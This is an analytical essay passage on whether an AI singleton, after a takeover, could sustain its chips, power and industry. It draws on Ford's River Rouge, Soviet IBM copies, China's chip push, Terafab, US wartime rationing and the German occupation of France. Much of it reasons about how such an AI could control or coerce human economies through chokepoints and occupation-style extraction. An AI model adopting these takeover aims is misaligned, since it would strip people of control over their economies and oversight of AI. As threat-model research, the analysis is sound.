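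Power is easier to simplify. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of the usual 25. Much of a normal panel's mass protects it from decades of weather, so a system that only has to last a year can use thin films instead. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, the system would take about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build it, compared with about a year for today's panels. Counting the factories and construction delays, Binder calculates that energy supply would allow a doubling every 9 to 23 days, depending on the version.

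The short life wastes little energy. A system that takes 10 days' output to build and lasts a year uses about 3 per cent of the energy it produces to replace itself, compared with 4 per cent for panels that take a year's output and last 25 years. But robots would have to rebuild the whole system every year, and if the panel factories stopped for a year, the AI would lose its power. An AI with ordinary panels could take a decade to fix the factories. Binder's design suits an economy that is trying to grow quickly, while an AI that mainly wants to last should probably use the thicker panels.

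Binder's system is also only a design. It relies on perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers and which nobody yet makes at the necessary scale. It still requires semiconductor manufacturing, since one of its factories would make silicon power devices, the switches that convert and control the current. Binder thinks robots and chips, with their longer supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does.

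### A core that buys its chips

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, from January 2026, proposes a self-contained core that uses outside chips from the beginning. The author, a manufacturing engineer, thinks the core can wait to make its own.

The author blames the failure of earlier attempts at full automation largely on bad engineering. A good change might raise a process from 99.99 to 99.995 per cent reliability, and a bad one might cut it to 99.9, but a weak engineer can't tell the difference until something breaks. If a product goes through 1,000 steps that must all succeed, it comes out good 90 per cent of the time when each step is 99.99 per cent reliable, but only 37 per cent of the time when each is 99.9 per cent reliable. The author thinks a million engineers as able as the author could automate the core, and expects AI to supply them, though in January the author thought language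 models couldn't yet design anything mechanical.

The evidence is one engineer's experience, including examples of equipment that companies built for themselves at a small fraction of a vendor's price. These examples make it plausible that an AI could do without many of today's machinery suppliers. But nobody has built the core, so the claim that it could make all of its own parts is a guess.

The core may need few outside parts per unit of output, as the author claims, but the author's further claim that it could grow independently doesn't follow. If the core grew tenfold with the same designs, it would need ten times as many chips.

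Even so, such a core would let a singleton concentrate on keeping a few chipmakers and their suppliers in business, rather than thousands of machinery suppliers. Whether it avoided detailed economic management would depend on the core's size, since running one as large as a big country's industry would itself take a lot of planning.

### From human workers to nanotechnology

An AI could reach high closure gradually, using people until it had enough machines. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, divides the process into three stages.

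| Stage | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Physical output rises about tenfold |
| Robots staff fully automated factories | The number of robots first doubles in about a year |
| Nanotechnology builds things on a tiny scale | Physical labour doubles in days or weeks |

The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three rough guesses: that better instructions make each worker twice as productive, that better planning triples the output of firms, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

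In an appendix, Forethought estimates the robots' doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing in 2022, which added about one dollar of value for every two dollars of plant and equipment. At that rate, it would take two years to produce new capital worth as much as its existing plant and equipment, and running factories day and night under better management would shorten this. The second method starts from a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 each. The robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would raise the cost and stretch the time to a year or two, but savings on human office work would then shorten it again. Both methods give a final estimate of a year or less, although Forethought later concludes in the same appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".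 For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The figure for nanotechnology comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A separate extrapolation from falling production costs gives a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. The width of that range is a good reason not to rely on the extrapolation. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident than usual in its methods.

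Both robot estimates are calculated in money, so they don't measure closure. A factory that produces its own value in a year can afford a second factory, but it can build one only if someone sells it the parts it doesn't make. A one-year doubling time would therefore be realistic for an AI that trades with the rest of the economy, but an AI on its own could sustain it only until its supply of chips ran out.

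Nanotechnology could remove this limit. Freitas and Merkle compare the chip machine with a proposed molecular arm that would have about 50 parts and four million atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, the arm would assemble its own mass in about four seconds. Nobody has built such an arm. The first stage, by contrast, needs no new kind of machine. During that stage the AI's own base would have very little closure, but the people working for it would include those who already know how to make chips.

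## States and firms that tried to build closed supply chains

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, but firms and governments have tried to bring long supply chains within one company or country. Ford Motor Company tried this with cars in the 1920s, and the Soviet Union tried it with computers from the late 1960s. China is now trying it with chips, and Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX have announced Terafab, a Texas plant that would make chips for both. All of them kept buying something from outside, and those purchases are a clue to what an AI would find hardest to make for itself.

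### Ford's cars and Ford's rubber

Henry Ford bought the site of the River Rouge complex, near Detroit, in 1915. His company already knew how to make cars, but building the complex took eleven years, from 1917 to 1928. Ore and coal arrived by ship, and cars left by road and rail. The complex had its own coke ovens, blast furnaces, steel mill, glassworks and power station. The company also owned iron mines, coal mines, forests and, for most of the 1920s, a railway.

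The Rouge was still far from closed. According to the Henry Ford museum, it never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. ASML has fewer today, yet it buys about 80 per cent of its bill of materials, while the Rouge made most of the components in a Ford. So the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how much a company depends on them.

More than 100,000 people worked at Ford's Rouge plant at its peak in the 1930s, about 5,000 of them in maintenance. The site had its own hospital, fire brigade and 100 miles of railway track. Ford's managers had to schedule their own steel mill so that the right sheets reached the stamping plant on time, while another carmaker would have ordered them from a steel company.

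Integration also made it expensive to change the product. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it stopped making cars for about six months, at a commonly estimated cost of $250 million. An AI could avoid much of this expense by keeping one design for decades. Ford later gave up some of its integration, selling the railway in 1929 and spinning off the steel mill in 1989.

The company had less success with rubber, which came mostly from British and Dutch colonies in Asia. In 1927 it acquired about 2.5 million acres of the Brazilian Amazon and began an estate called Fordlandia. The rubber tree is native to the Amazon, but so is a fungus that destroys its leaves. Wild trees grow far apart, which slows the fungus. Ford's managers planted rubber trees in dense rows, which let the fungus spread from tree to tree. Asian plantations could use dense rows because the fungus had not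 reached Asia.

Ford started a second estate nearby at Belterra in 1934. It produced roughly 750 tons of latex in 1942, far short of the 38,000 the company had hoped for. In 1945 Ford sold both estates to the Brazilian government for about $250,000, after spending some $20 million. The spending couldn't make up for the managers' lack of knowledge about growing rubber, and a tree takes about six years to yield latex, so they had to wait years to learn whether a change had worked.

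Ford also had to manage more of its workers' lives at Fordlandia than at the Rouge. Workers in Detroit could buy food and rent homes from others, but in the forest the company had to supply houses, clean water, schools and meals. It also tried to control what workers ate and drank. In December 1930 a dispute in the canteen turned into a riot. Because there was little local economy to buy from, Ford came close to detailed economic management, though only for a town. An AI that sent human workers somewhere remote would have to do the same, but it could avoid this by sending robots.

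### The Soviet copy of IBM

Soviet engineers designed their own capable computers in the 1950s and 1960s, but the models were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. In December 1967 the government decided to build a family of machines that could run programs written for IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964 and first delivered in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

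The United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc, so the Soviet chip programme obtained some of what it needed illegally. The CIA reported in 1985 that Soviet agencies had acquired Western chipmaking machines through front companies. In *Chip War*, Miller describes how the minister for electronics ordered engineers to copy an American chip exactly. Engineers could reproduce the circuit this way, but they couldn't learn from the chip how pure the chemicals were or how the American engineers had set their machines.

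Copying also kept the Soviet industry behind. Its engineers could begin only once the original existed, so by the time they finished even a perfect copy, the Americans had moved on to newer designs. This was a serious failure for a state competing with the United States, but it would matter much less to a singleton with no rivals, which could use the same design for as long as it worked. By that standard the programme did fairly well, since it produced thousands of usable mainframes.

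Soviet accounts are a poor guide to the programme's cost because officials set the prices. Evidence from East Germany, a partner in the programme, is more useful. In October 1989 its chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the country's leaders that East German microelectronic components cost several times the international level and that using them required subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year.

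The programme gave planners a lot to coordinate. One Soviet ministry built the mainframes, another made the chips and a third built minicomputers. Allied countries took on other parts of the work; Bulgaria, for example, specialised in disk drives. A computer factory that received bad chips couldn't simply change supplier, and had to get help from a different ministry with its own targets to meet.

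### China's chips

China's chip programme is the closest present test of whether a large economy can rebuild the chip supply chain. Kwang and Lee recount in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to China's wider chip industry in 2022. China cannot buy EUV machines. Its national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014, and local governments have spent more.

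#### How advanced the chips are

The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made for Huawei in late 2025. According to a Chinese summary of the results, 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 process. TSMC began making N6 chips in volume in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind TSMC on density. N+3 is also 38 per cent less dense than Intel's newest process, according to James's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026).

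Density doesn't guarantee performance. The Kirin's largest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small cores does 20 per cent more work on one watt. By those figures the Kirin core uses about five times as much energy for the same work, though part of the gap comes from core design rather than SMIC's process.

SMIC reached this density without EUV by using older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and extra rounds of deposition and etching, which turn each line the machine prints into four. An analyst quoted by Kwang and Lee says the extra steps raise the risk of misalignment and defects, and so lower yields. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. An anonymous industry expert, quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, says chips made this way cost several times as much as those from competitors with EUV.

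Huawei's newer chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, was in phones by September 2026. Huawei claims that the 9050 series has 53.5 per cent higher transistor density, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Outside analysts found two stacked chips and think that SMIC made the computing chip with N+3 and the memory chip with the older N+2, according to *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026). If they are right, the density gain came from stacking, and SMIC prints no finer than it did a year earlier. The same article says that Huawei reportedly uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may be a sign of production difficulties.

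This may be good enough for an AI. Amazon says it has never retired Nvidia's A100, which was made on a TSMC process older than N6. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). If 9 per cent of a million chips failed each year, replacing them would take 90,000 chips a year. Huawei shipped more than six times that number in half a year, although one of its chips generally does less work than one of Nvidia's best.

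China may still depend on other countries to make AI accelerators. In 2025 the teardown firm TechInsights found TSMC processor chips and Korean memory in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. Global Times reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026) that another Chinese company, MetaX, says it makes its C600 accelerator with an entirely domestic process. Even if that is true, the process could still use imported machines.

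#### Who makes the machines

Official trade figures are weak evidence of supply-chain independence. Chinese customs data, cited in Global Times' *Chinese semiconductor firms report strong performances* (2026), show that the value of chip exports rose 103.9 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. But the average price rose 95.8 per cent, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4 per cent. Some of these exports also come from foreign companies with plants in China.

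Estimates of the Chinese share of equipment depend on what is counted. *Shanghai Securities News*, another state newspaper, puts the domestic share of equipment for older kinds of chip at 55 per cent in 2025, up from about 35 per cent in 2024. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) covers Chinese chip plants in general and gives 35 per cent of the tools installed in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. That figure comes from the Chinese analysis firm JW Insights, which also puts the domestic share of sales at 23 per cent, according to a Korean news report, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). If both percentages cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs little more than half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese companies may be charging less for similar tools, or selling mostly simpler ones.

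There is some evidence that China's chip-tool makers are charging less. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but gross margins mostly didn't rise.

Lithography is the largest gap in China's chip supply chain. In July, Reuters reported that a state-owned company called Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between lens and wafer to print finer patterns. The report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relies on one unnamed source, who says the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Another press report puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in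 2027.

The expert in The Insider is sceptical. Aishengna absorbed staff from SMEE, which had promised a machine for 28-nanometre chips for about a decade but had only got as far as series production of one for 90-nanometre chips. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML machines, so it also needs a way to maintain those machines.

#### The EUV prototype

Chinese scientists completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation summarised in Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The engineers had trouble reproducing Zeiss's optics. The government aimed to make chips with the machine by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more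 realistic.

The builders of China's reported EUV lithography prototype took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand or through intermediaries. They also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts while cameras film their desks, and they earn bonuses when they succeed. Former ASML engineers worked on the project under false names. One of Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been impossible without these engineers, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

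News since then has added little certainty. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date. The startup Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent domestic components and produces more than 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company didn't switch it on. Early models of one ASML series had sources of 125 to 150 watts after losses, which Langdao's figure apparently doesn't subtract.

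In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced an earlier type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. If the project's insiders are right about 2030, China will have taken about 11 years, roughly half as long as ASML. The outside experts' view implies at least 17 years, even with ASML's machines to study and some of its former staff to help.

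#### How China organises it

China coordinates this effort with a mixture of command and trade. Huawei links research institutes and companies in work that involves thousands of engineers, and keeps its own teams apart for secrecy. But toolmakers compete for orders, and the government supplies money and a reason to buy Chinese equipment without deciding what every toolmaker produces. SMIC has also licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, according to 虎嗅网.

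China's approach looks more successful than the Soviet system of competing ministries, but the difference in organisation doesn't fully explain why. China also trades with most of the world and could legally import Western chipmaking machines for decades.

### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a plant that would make processors and memory and package them together in one place. SpaceX plans to power it with gas generators and draw its water from a nearby reservoir, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The goal is a million wafers a month, about 700,000 of them for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. The same article gives a budget of $16.8 billion for the first phase and up to $119 billion in total.

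Very little of this exists, and neither plant has made a chip. Tesla broke ground on a small research plant near Austin in April. At the main site, in Grimes County, drone footage from mid-September showed workers digging foundations and placing steel reinforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026).

| Milestone | Musk's target | Outside estimate |
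|---|---|---|
| Research plant | First test chip around the second quarter of 2027 | Building finished in mid-2027, equipment in place six months later |
| Main plant | Volume production in the second half of 2028 | Volume production by mid-2030 |

The outside estimates come from SemiAnalysis. Musk calls his dates very aggressive, with "big error bars". If SemiAnalysis is right, Musk's first test chip is due before the research plant has the machines to make it.

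Terafab would still buy nearly all of its important equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) lists lithography machines from ASML and other tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Tesla and SpaceX are also talking to about ten Korean equipment makers. Intel would supply the manufacturing process. Nobody has named a partner for the memory process, which about 70 per cent of the planned wafers would need. In the meantime, Musk plans to bring a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia GPUs online by mid-2027.

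At full size, Terafab would depend heavily on ASML. If each of 300,000 logic wafers a month went through an EUV machine 25 times, and each machine handled 220 wafers an hour without stopping, the plant would need 47 machines. That is more than 40 per cent of the 110 that ASML plans to be able to make in 2028, not counting any needed for memory chips. Terafab would combine several steps of chipmaking in one plant, but it wouldn't reduce its owners' dependence on the companies that make the machines.

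### What carries over to an AI

| Project | Time | What still came from outside | Who coordinated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Rouge | 11 years to build | Goods from at least 6,000 suppliers | One company |
| Ford's rubber estates | 18 years, then sold | Nearly all of Ford's rubber | Managers who also ran the towns |
| Soviet computers | About 5 years to the first IBM-compatible machines | Designs and some chipmaking machines | Several ministries and allied governments |
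| China's chips | 12 years since the first national fund | Most equipment by value, and expertise from former ASML staff | The state, Huawei and competing firms |
| Terafab | 2 to 4 years planned | The logic process and nearly all major machines | Tesla and SpaceX, with Intel |

An AI might have plenty of the expertise and labor that these builders lacked. Tesla and SpaceX have no experience in making chips, and China had to recruit ASML's former engineers in secret. Once an AI had learned the work, it could copy that knowledge to every plant. The Shenzhen project has 100 graduates taking machines apart, while an AI with enough robots and machines could have thousands of robots doing the same. It would still have to wait for test wafers, as Ford had to wait for trees to grow.

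All of these states and firms could draw on a working world economy. The Soviet Union had IBM computers to copy, and China had old ASML machines to buy at auction. So these cases don't show what would happen to an AI that had destroyed the economy around it. It would still have the machines and any surviving records, but it couldn't hire a retired engineer or order a missing part.

A singleton that kept the economy running would be better placed than China is now. No government could stop ASML from selling to it, and it could openly pay Zeiss's engineers to train its own systems. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted by Kwang and Lee, sees China's ability to fund its chip industry without worrying about returns as a major advantage over Western firms. A singleton would have the same advantage.

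An AI singleton would still have to coordinate whatever production it brought in-house. Ford's managers had to decide how much steel and glass to make once they stopped leaving those decisions to other firms, and economic theory gives reasons why such coordination gets harder as an organisation grows. Yet Ford's River Rouge plant employed only about 0.2 per cent of American workers at its peak. Ford planned car production from the ore upwards, but it didn't plan the production of the shoes or bread that its workers bought from others.

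## Wartime and occupied economies run through a few controls

Henry Ford only wanted cars, so he could leave shoes and bread to other firms. A government at war wants a large share of what industry can make, from companies that had planned to make something else. The American war economy of 1942 to 1945 is therefore a hard test of the dependence argument's third premise, that industries won't supply a ruler unless someone coordinates them in detail.

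Those industries did supply the government. Munitions output, measured in 1943 prices, rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943 (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996). Historians disagree about how much planning contributed to this increase.

### When every order is urgent

The government began by giving each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first. But an officer who gave his contract the top rating, A-1, couldn't be blamed if the goods arrived late, so officers gave A-1 to almost everything. Contractors, who could rate their orders to subcontractors, did the same. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later added ratings above it. By then an A-1 rating allowed a firm to seek materials but didn't guarantee it would get them.

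The armed services had also ordered more than industry could make. In January 1942 the new War Production Board added up their programmes for the year and got about $60 billion, when it thought $40 billion was feasible. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war administration, industry beat that estimate by 10 per cent. More than a quarter of the programme was still unmet. No system of ratings could have prevented this, because ratings only determine which orders are filled first, and they can't do even that when most orders have the same rating.

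Some shipyards held steel that they couldn't use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed steel for convoy escorts. Many production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving. Ordering less had to come before any other remedy. The Army cut its 1942 supply programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered.

The board also tried controlling production in more detail. Under its Production Requirements Plan, about 10,000 large contractors reported their orders and stocks, and the board decided how much of each material every plant could buy. The plan became compulsory in October 1942, and within weeks Time magazine described it as strangled by its own red tape. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier history that attributes the plan's failure to a shortage of staff, too little time to prepare and opposition inside the board.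 An AI would not lack staff, so the failure is only weak evidence that an AI would fail at the same job.

### Three metals

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board in September, announced a replacement on 2 November 1942. His Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, in a fixed list of forms and shapes set out in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). The system worked as follows:

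1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal it needed.
2. The board compared the estimates with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the quarter.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed parts of their allotments to subcontractors, who passed parts to their own suppliers.
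5. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment number, and reported their shipments to the board.

Firms that sold common parts to many customers got their metal directly from the board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. There were seven claimant agencies at first and, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1943), fourteen by August 1943. The board could therefore set the broad pattern of arms production by negotiating with about a dozen agencies, without knowing how much steel any factory needed.

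Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 364 | 331 | 345 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 728 | 686 | 782 |

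The agencies asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts. They then passed on only part of what they received, and contractors lost or ignored some of that, so the board deliberately allotted more steel than it expected the mills to make. For copper and aluminium, the agencies passed on less than the expected supply. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the metals were no longer very scarce, since firms would not have let valuable ration tickets go to waste.

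The board employed 22,847 people at its peak in February 1943, before the plan took effect, and 12,963 at the end of 1944, according to its report *War Production in 1944*. During 1944 it cut applications for metal from 210,000 a year to 120,000. This was relatively easy because 15 per cent of the steel applications had accounted for 90 per cent of the steel. The staff figures exclude the purchasing officers in the armed services and the clerks at thousands of contractors, who did most of the allocation.

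### Valves, tyres and cotton

Controlling three metals was not enough, because a shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still be waiting for valves. From February 1943 the board also scheduled the production and delivery of critical components, including motors, bearings and pumps, and buyers needed the board's approval to order the scarcest ones. In June it began tracing which ship, tank or rubber plant each component was for, but it dropped the tracing in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

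Rubber, oil and food had their own administrators. The board began allocating wood pulp to paper mills in 1943, and in 1944 it added special plans for tyres and lumber and allotted cotton cloth in 32 categories. Other agencies fixed prices and wages, rationed shoes and meat, and decided which workers the Army could draft. By the spring of 1944, the board thought that shortages of workers and common components were limiting war production more than any shortage of metal.

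This spread of controls is the best evidence for the third premise. Officials who had meant to ration three metals ended up deciding how much cotton duck mills should weave. But they added controls where they found shortages, which came mostly from the size of the war programme, and they removed controls when supplies improved.

### A gold rush

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to explain the success of American war production, though many historians credit the plan with it. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and production then fell because orders fell.

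Landon-Lane and Rockoff also looked for changes in the growth of monthly output. For most kinds of munitions, growth sped up sharply in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Ammunition production sped up again in February 1943, but before the plan took effect. In shipbuilding, where the records are unusually good, output per hour of work rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak. The plan could have added at most this much, and they attribute most of the rise to shipyards getting better at building the same ship many times.

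Their own explanation is that the government offered such good prices that firms and workers rushed in, which they compare to the California gold rush of 1849. After-tax company profits rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. The aluminium maker Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered it contracts with large profits and little risk.

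The timing makes it very unlikely that the Controlled Materials Plan caused the boom. But money alone may not have been enough, because the government had also stopped companies from making many civilian goods. Carmakers had to stop making civilian cars in February 1942, and nobody knows how many tanks they would have built if they could have kept selling cars. The American case shows that a ruler can redirect an industrial economy within about two years by combining generous payment with bans and rationing, while leaving companies in control of their own factories.

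A singleton that only wanted to maintain its machines would have a far easier task. Replacing and powering a million chips would take about 0.03 per cent of American output, which is too little to cause a general shortage. Even priority ratings might work for it, since they failed when too many orders had the top rating. The American government still uses a version of them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. It can put one of two ratings on a defence contract, and suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones. This causes little trouble in normal times because most orders are unrated. An AI that wanted its industrial base to double every year would face the same problem as the War Production Board did in 1942.

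### What Germany took from France

American companies were mostly willing to help their government. A dominant AI might have to deal with people who hated it, so military occupation is a closer comparison. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examines Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He argues that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing its people to collaborate.

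German-occupied France is the largest case in Western Europe. It supplied about half of the income that Germany extracted there, by Liberman's estimate, although Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway paid at higher rates. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the French payments for each year:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
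|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are probably somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss a large black market. But the payments exclude the goods German forces looted, mostly in 1940.

Germany billed France, at first 400 million francs a day, and left the collaborating government at Vichy to find the money. It did not work out how France should produce all this. Vichy raised 30 per cent through taxes, 36 per cent by borrowing, and the rest by creating money. German buyers then spent the francs on French goods. Arnoult, a French finance inspector, wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". The exchange rate also made the goods very cheap for them.

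Fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, many of them too old or unfit for combat, administered France until 1943, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. That was roughly one officer for every thousand people in a population of about 40 million. The count excludes the German troops and police who made resistance dangerous, and the French officials, policemen and factory managers who did most of the work of running the country. In *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, White attributes the steady flow of resources to the collaboration of the French elite and the acquiescence of most of the population.

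Germany sometimes damaged its own supply by drafting French workers for factories in Germany, which reduced what France could produce. In September 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed to exempt workers at French plants that were producing for Germany. He was in effect admitting that a worker could be more useful staying with his own machines and foremen than being taken to Germany.

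Money was also of limited use to the Germans, who at first received occupation payments faster than they could spend them. French output fell during the occupation, and Liberman blames a shortage of raw materials more than resistance. An AI that taxed the world could have the same problem if the goods it wanted didn't exist.

### Where conquest paid badly

Liberman finds that extraction did poorly when the conquered region had little industry, when the occupier lacked the will to use force or the time to invest, or when it cared more about strategy than profit. In the Ruhr in 1923, German miners and railwaymen refused to work for the French and Belgian armies, and their government in Berlin paid them to stay idle. The resistance lasted about eight months, until Berlin, which the occupiers did not control, could no longer afford to pay them. A singleton would face no outside government that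 could support strikers, though they could still live for a while on savings or food they grew themselves.

Germany had much less economic success in occupied Ukraine than in occupied France. The retreating Soviet authorities had moved or wrecked much of the machinery, and the Germans starved and terrorised the people who were left. The coal mines of the Donbas, among the largest in Europe, no longer had a working society to run them, and they produced only a small fraction of their prewar output under German control.

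Alex Danchev reviewed Liberman's book in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) and thought its answer was firm but "so heavily" qualified "as to be almost abstract". Liberman claims only that invaders can use captured industries for their own purposes. This is a weak claim for a historian asking whether conquest was worth the losses of the war, but it is almost exactly what matters here, because a dominant AI would already have taken those losses.

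A more serious doubt is that the result may not carry over to chips. Occupied factories in the 1940s mostly made things they already knew how to make, and much of their supply chain lay within the area Germany controlled. Frightened engineers may be worse at solving new problems than at repeating old work. A singleton could limit the number of new problems by keeping the same chip designs for decades, and its territory would include every supplier. But it would still need people to work out why a production line had started making bad chips, and that kind of work is hard to force.

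The French case also lasted only four years. Occhino and colleagues estimate that paying for it required a 16 per cent cut in consumption for twenty years, and labour drafts and wage and price controls added to the burden. This is a reason to doubt that any ruler could take a third of a country's output indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could take a thousandth of that share.

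### Oil behind a fence

Germany needed France as a whole to keep working, whereas the companies that the anthropologist James Ferguson describes in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005) need almost nothing from the country around them. His title responds to James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which is about governments that map, count and standardise their populations to control them. Ferguson argues that oil companies in parts of Africa have no use for such knowledge. They secure a small, valuable area, extract the oil and leave the rest of the country largely ungoverned.

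Ferguson's main example is Angola, where most of the oil lies offshore. Foreign companies bring in skilled workers, house them in guarded compounds and ship the oil abroad, and little of the wealth reaches ordinary Angolans. Oil production grew several times over during a civil war that lasted, with pauses, from 1975 to 2002. Ferguson contrasts Angola's oil industry with Zambia's older copper mines, which employed many more people and built towns, schools and hospitals for them. An enclave with few workers needs much less of a society around it, so robots would make enclaves easier for an AI to run.

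The oil enclaves manage with so little local industry because they import nearly everything else, including drilling equipment, spare parts, engineers and much of the engineers' food. The companies could ignore Angola's factories because factories in Texas and Norway were working normally. A singleton could fence off a copper mine or a solar farm in the same way, but it would still need an ordinary economy somewhere to make the imports. It couldn't isolate everything its industrial base depends on, because that includes the optics works in Germany, the chemical plants in Japan and the towns where their workers live.

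### What the managers need

In the American plan, the French occupation and the Angolan enclaves, the ruler controlled something producers couldn't do without, or paid for the finished goods, and left the rest to existing managers. When steel mills accepted only numbered orders, every factory that used steel had to stay within its allotment. Its manager still decided which machines to run and whom to hire, and he had good reason not to waste steel because he couldn't replace it. A singleton that controlled electricity, or one of the chokepoints in chipmaking, could limit other uses of industry in the same way. Withholding an input can stop a factory but can't make anyone work well, so the singleton would pay for the goods it wanted.

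This arrangement depends on the managers and skilled workers staying in their jobs. A violent takeover could kill or scatter them. They could also leave gradually after a peaceful takeover, if the AI made people so rich that nobody wanted to work nights in a chip plant, or if young people saw no point in learning a trade that robots would soon take over. The wartime cases were too short to test this, because few workers retire in four years. An AI that expected to need people for thirty years would have to keep training new workers.

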